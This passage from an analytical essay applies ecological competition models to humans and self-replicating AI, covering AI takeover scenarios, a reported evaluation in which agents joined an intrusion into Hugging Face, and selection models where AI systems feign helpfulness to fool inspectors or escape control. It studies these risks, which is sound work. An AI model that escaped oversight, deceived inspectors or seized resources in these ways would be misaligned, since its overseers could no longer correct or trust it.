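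Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion is evidence that agents can act outside the limits people set for them, but the evaluation did not test replication. Even a copy running on a hijacked server would still need hardware that people built and electricity that they supply.

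To maintain themselves physically, AI systems would also need mines, factories and power stations that work without people. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, examine part of this problem for humanoid robots. They distinguish today's robots, which humans manufacture, from a hypothetical population that helps to build its own successors. Such a population can enlarge itself only if

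(r_A/δ_A)e^(K_R a)

is above 1. Here r_A is the rate at which each robot contributes to making new ones, δ_A is the rate at which robots wear out, and a is the number of robots in billions. K_R measures how much a larger stock increases each robot's productivity.

If each robot contributes 0.05 new robots a year, 10% wear out annually and K_R is 1, a small stock replaces only half of its losses. The stock becomes self-amplifying at about 690 million robots. Below that number, the robots would gradually disappear if human-run factories closed, much as a species with a strong Allee effect declines when it is rare. In one explicitly conditional scenario, the number of humanoids rises from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. Outnumbering people would not by itself mean that robots had displaced anyone.

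### What limit would they share?

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, which expected their annual consumption to roughly double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Only part of this is for AI. Solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre would need about 11,000 square kilometres to supply all 945 terawatt-hours, or 0.02% of the area of the world's farmland. A new data centre can strain a local grid, but competition for land is negligible globally.

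Land does not currently set the size of the human population either. Zaccone and colleagues use the United Nations' median projection, in which the population grows from 8.23 billion in 2025 to 9.66 billion in 2050 and later peaks and declines. People are having fewer children for reasons other than a shortage of farmland, so the projected peak is not a carrying capacity in the equations' sense. If human numbers fell while AI systems multiplied, that would not show that one had caused the other.

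Humans and AI systems might compete for income before they compete seriously for land. Most people pay for food and housing with wages, and AI systems could reduce wages without occupying any farmland. The online essay *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues that even if AI progress is slow and peaceful, keeping humans alive will become a less and less profitable use of resources. But total income can grow, unlike the fixed daily ration in Gause's tubes. AI systems could increase output so much that people become richer while receiving a smaller share of it.

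Humans and machines also need different things. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, points out that machines do not need oxygen or organic food, and that bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved. These different needs are a good reason to expect incomplete overlap, but they do not guarantee coexistence. Solar panels and crops still need sunlight on the same land, and even a small overlap can exclude humans if α₂₁K₁ is large enough.

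### Separation by location

In *The Limits to AIs*, Ugo Bardi, who credits the AI model Claude as his co-writer, expects humans and AI systems to end up in different places. He argues that competitive exclusion requires only things that replicate, vary and differ in how well they persist, whether or not they are conscious. AI model designs meet this description, although humans still decide which ones to copy. Bardi expects AI systems to compete with humans mainly by covering land with solar panels, which in the extreme case would leave no room for any living thing.

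Bardi compares a possible boundary between humans and AI systems to a treeline on a mountain. Trees shade out grass below the line, but grass survives above it, where trees cannot grow. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and he estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. He also expects AI systems to move mostly into space, where sunlight delivers an uninterrupted 1,360 watts per square metre. He estimates that this is ten to fifteen times what the Earth's surface receives, after allowing for night and weather.

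Expanding into space could greatly increase K₁ without taking farmland, which weakens the argument for exclusion. The treeline comparison is less convincing, because trees cannot survive above the treeline, whereas a solar panel in a cloudy country still produces power. Once AI systems had filled the deserts, they might expand into worse land as long as the power was worth more than the panels. Bardi recognises that they could do this but thinks they would prefer to concentrate their resources in space. The human refuge would also have to be large, like the conifer forests that protect red squirrels.

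Even in Bardi's hopeful outcome, humans would lose a lot. They would keep the temperate and polar regions, but AI systems would have mined most of the remaining minerals. The human population would be smaller and might have to live with less technology.

The essay *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* proposes that humans and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, would separate economically as well as physically. It argues that the two would value such different things that their economies would barely interact, and that future humans might feel as if ASI had never happened. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, this would mean that both competition coefficients are close to zero.

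Critics replied that unusual goals can still require ordinary materials. As humans' wants have become more sophisticated, they have led to vast farming and strip-mining rather than less use of land. A system that starts on Earth would also find Earth's resources easier to reach than those of the asteroids. The essay's author accepted that separation could fail if ASI faced shortages early on, and that the transition would be extremely dangerous. This is a major concession, because humans could die out during the transition, before the two reached an equilibrium in which both could live.

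### Is there time for conditions to change?

The equations can predict a slow decline in the human population even after AI systems pass the threshold. Suppose humans can grow by at most 3% a year and K₁ is 1.2 trillion instances, 20% above the threshold in the first example. A small human population would then shrink by 0.6% a year and take about 115 years to halve. New AI models replace old ones in far less time, so the coefficients would almost certainly change during the decline.

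Humans would persist among many competing AI systems only if the human population tended to recover when it was small. Competition between the AI systems does not provide this. If ten kinds of AI share the land, humans experience the combined harm of all ten, and the surviving kinds could all be machines. The paradox of the plankton, in which dozens of algae persist on a few nutrients, has inspired the suggestion that humans might persist in the same way. Constant change, which Hutchinson proposed as the explanation for the plankton, could delay the exclusion of humans but would not prevent it without this tendency to recover.

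Malicious software that spread through the most common family of models could help more, much as viruses protect rare bacteria by killing common ones. But it would protect humans only if it reduced the total land and energy that AI systems used, and other AI systems did not replace the infected ones.

### When would selection favour helpful AI?

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao built a model of when natural selection would favour such behaviour. Each AI instance belongs to a lineage, a group that shares a design and infrastructure, so all its members can fail at once. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed instance spends everything on its own replication. A shared failure occurs with probability p in each cycle of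 training and deployment. Humans then restore instances, ideally only those that have helped them.

Helping humans is then insurance, which reduces a lineage's replication in normal cycles but helps it recover from a shared failure. If restoration is all that humans offer, selection favours an aligned share of at most p/c. When failures happen in 2% of cycles (p) and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources (c), this limit is 20%.

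The 20% figure assumes that humans identify helpful instances perfectly and that AI lineages cannot restore themselves. The more a lineage can do for itself, the less it gains from helping humans. With the same parameter values, selection favours zero alignment once the lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about a fifth of human capacity, a limit Lo and Zhao call the autonomy threshold. A lineage can therefore stop benefiting from alignment before it is fully independent of humans.

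Some alignment may also be too little to prevent human decline. As AI systems become very numerous relative to humans, the aligned share needed to keep the human population growing is

(β₋ − γ_H/Λ∞)/(β₊ + β₋).

Here β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity to human growth, β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity, γ_H is the human growth rate without AI, and Λ∞ is the greatest weight that AI activity can have in human growth. If that weight has no upper limit and the harm is half as large as the benefit, the required share of aligned instances is one-third. If selection led to a share of only 20%, humans would decline.

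In the Lotka–Volterra equations α₂₁ is constant, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model the average effect of an AI instance on humans can change from harmful to helpful as the aligned share rises. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed activity harms humans instead of deriving the harm from land use or wages, so their model cannot establish the second premise.

When the aligned share is too low, the outcome depends on whether AI systems can recover without people. If they can, and also grow faster than humans, the human population falls to zero in the model. If they depend entirely on humans to restore them, human decline leads to AI decline, which gives humans a chance to recover. The original predator–prey equations have a similar feedback.

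An aligned share that starts too low can still rise in time. Lo and Zhao simulated AI systems that could recover and outgrow humans without help, but in which a larger human population provided more restoration and so encouraged more alignment. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with the same starting populations and parameter values but different random failures. In 52% of runs, the aligned share exceeded the required 0.32 within ten human generations, and the human population then kept growing. In one successful run, five common failures in the first human generation slowed AI growth long enough for alignment to catch up. In an unsuccessful run, a single failure did not slow AI growth for long enough.

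The 52% comes from parameter values that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts. The simulation also assumes that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. In a separate calculation with 50 AI generations per human generation, AI behaviour typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to what selection favoured, so the race could be decided before selection had much effect.

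They also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameter values and found enough alignment in only 2.4% of them. Making any one of four assumptions more favourable raised this share to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing all four raised it to 99.7%. Rewarding helpful systems in normal times as well, by an amount equal to 20% of their usual growth, raised the share from 2.4% to 36.4%. Even in the other 97.6% of the original combinations, AI cannot drive humans to extinction, because the model allows that only when AI systems can restore themselves, and these combinations give them no such ability.

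### Which outcome would follow?

If AI systems did become self-maintaining competitors, the growth-when-rare tests would give the usual four combinations.

| Outcome | α₂₁K₁ | α₁₂K₂ | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems exclude humans | Above K₂ | Below K₁ | AI systems run their own supply chains and take most of the farmland |
| Humans exclude AI systems | Below K₂ | Above K₁ | People shut down independent AI systems faster than these can spread |
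| Stable coexistence | Below K₂ | Below K₁ | AI systems rely mainly on deserts or space, and humans on farmland |
| Founder control | Above K₂ | Above K₁ | Each side can suppress the other once it is established |

Founder control matters here because people can switch off far more computing power than they use. Suppose K₁ is 2 trillion and each instance displaces 0.01 of a person. An established AI population then crowds humans as much as 20 billion people would, so a small human population declines. But if each of 10 billion people restrains AI growth as much as 250 instances would, together they have the effect of 2.5 trillion instances, and a small AI population declines too. Humans could therefore prevent an AI population from establishing itself but might be unable to remove it later.

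However, humans' ability to restrain AI systems depends more on who controls the power supply, who can detect unauthorised copies and whether governments cooperate than on the number of people. A few thousand operators with that control could stop many AI systems, while ten billion people without it might have almost no effect. Humans could therefore lose their advantage even if their population did not shrink.

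### Property, law and deliberate choice

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care more about sharing laws with robots than about sharing values. Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values* compares choosing early robots to choosing immigrants, who should above all be productive and law-abiding. Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values* quotes his comparison for a later era, when robots are much more capable than people. Humans would then be like pensioners choosing a country to retire in. They would have few skills to sell, so they would mostly need their neighbours to respect their property.

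In this view, people who own enough can survive without being competitive workers. *Seek Peace, Not Values* suggests that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants, even among much richer neighbours. It also acknowledges that rich neighbours can outbid poorer people for scarce things both want, such as a sea view, and that this problem can get worse as the two groups become more alike. This is close to an economic version of niche overlap.

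The scarce thing could also be farmland. Suppose humans own 1% of an economy that has grown a thousandfold, so they are ten times as rich as when they owned all of it. If AI systems bid up the price of food a hundredfold, a household that used to spend a tenth of its income on food would have to spend all of its income on it. People who owned farmland would be safer if they could keep it.

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* doubts that humans and self-copying AI systems could coexist. It argues that property rights give way when taking property brings a large enough gain in efficiency, as when farmers displaced nomads and English landowners enclosed common land, both by force. Hanson answers that AI systems would avoid seizing human property because doing so could lead them to fight each other. The essay replies that AI systems would gain much less from robbing one another, since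 they could share improvements instead, so they could respect each other's property while taking that of humans.

The dispute is partly about whether AI systems could treat human property differently from their own. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that seizing property is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next. He would give AI systems property of their own. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), they would then come to rely on the same system that protects humans. An older AI system might have particular reason to support this protection if it expected newer ones to surpass it. But this reason would be much weaker if AI systems could reliably distinguish human property from their own.

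Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems would each do best to disempower or destroy the other, even though both would lose heavily from the conflict. Rights to hold property and make contracts would let them trade peacefully instead. Trade gives AI systems a reason to keep the peace as long as people have something worth buying, but it offers less protection to Hanson's pensioners.

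These proposals are also in tension with Lo and Zhao's model. An AI system that owns property could pay for its own repairs and computing power, which might push its lineage past the autonomy threshold. Property could reduce both the incentive for violence and the incentive to help humans. It is unknown which effect would be larger.

Other writers doubt that human institutions would continue to protect people. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI developers could favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how growing reliance on AI could gradually erode human influence. The Scientific American article illustrates the competitive pressure with two countries governed by AI. One is run for its citizens' pleasure, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. If the second grew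 2 percentage points faster each year, its economy would double relative to the first country's in about 35 years, and it might eventually take over.

The equations cannot represent a decision to prevent exclusion. Squirrels cannot make such a decision, but governments could cap computing power, reserve farmland for food or require people to approve every new data centre. In the first example, a cap of 500 billion instances would keep α₂₁K₁ below K₂ even if the land could support more. Such laws could take effect before AI systems had done any harm, whereas competition in the equations acts only through the populations already present.

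*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) includes such institutions in a model of physical, psychological and social interactions. Chakraborty calls the desired relationship "conditional mutualism under governance", meaning that humans and AI systems benefit each other within rules that keep the arrangement fair and reversible. His simulations reach a high level of coexistence with moderate governance, while too little or too much can lead to domination or to a relationship of little benefit. But his equations treat governance as a stabilising force, so they cannot show whether real governments would provide one.

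Lo and Zhao's model suggests that enforcement would also have to be accurate. In one example, helping humans reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping control by 20%. Inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Penalties that reduce replication by about 12% to 56% then favour honest compliance. Weaker penalties favour systems that ignore humans, while stronger ones favour systems that only appear to help, because honest systems lose too much when inspectors misjudge them.

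People also have to keep paying for inspection. If everyone benefits from well-behaved AI but only some pay to check it, each person has a reason to leave that to others. In the model, once control ends and humans no longer distinguish helpful systems from the rest, the helpful ones fall behind. If helping reduces their growth by 5% per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, their numbers relative to self-directed systems fall to about 8% of the starting level in that time.
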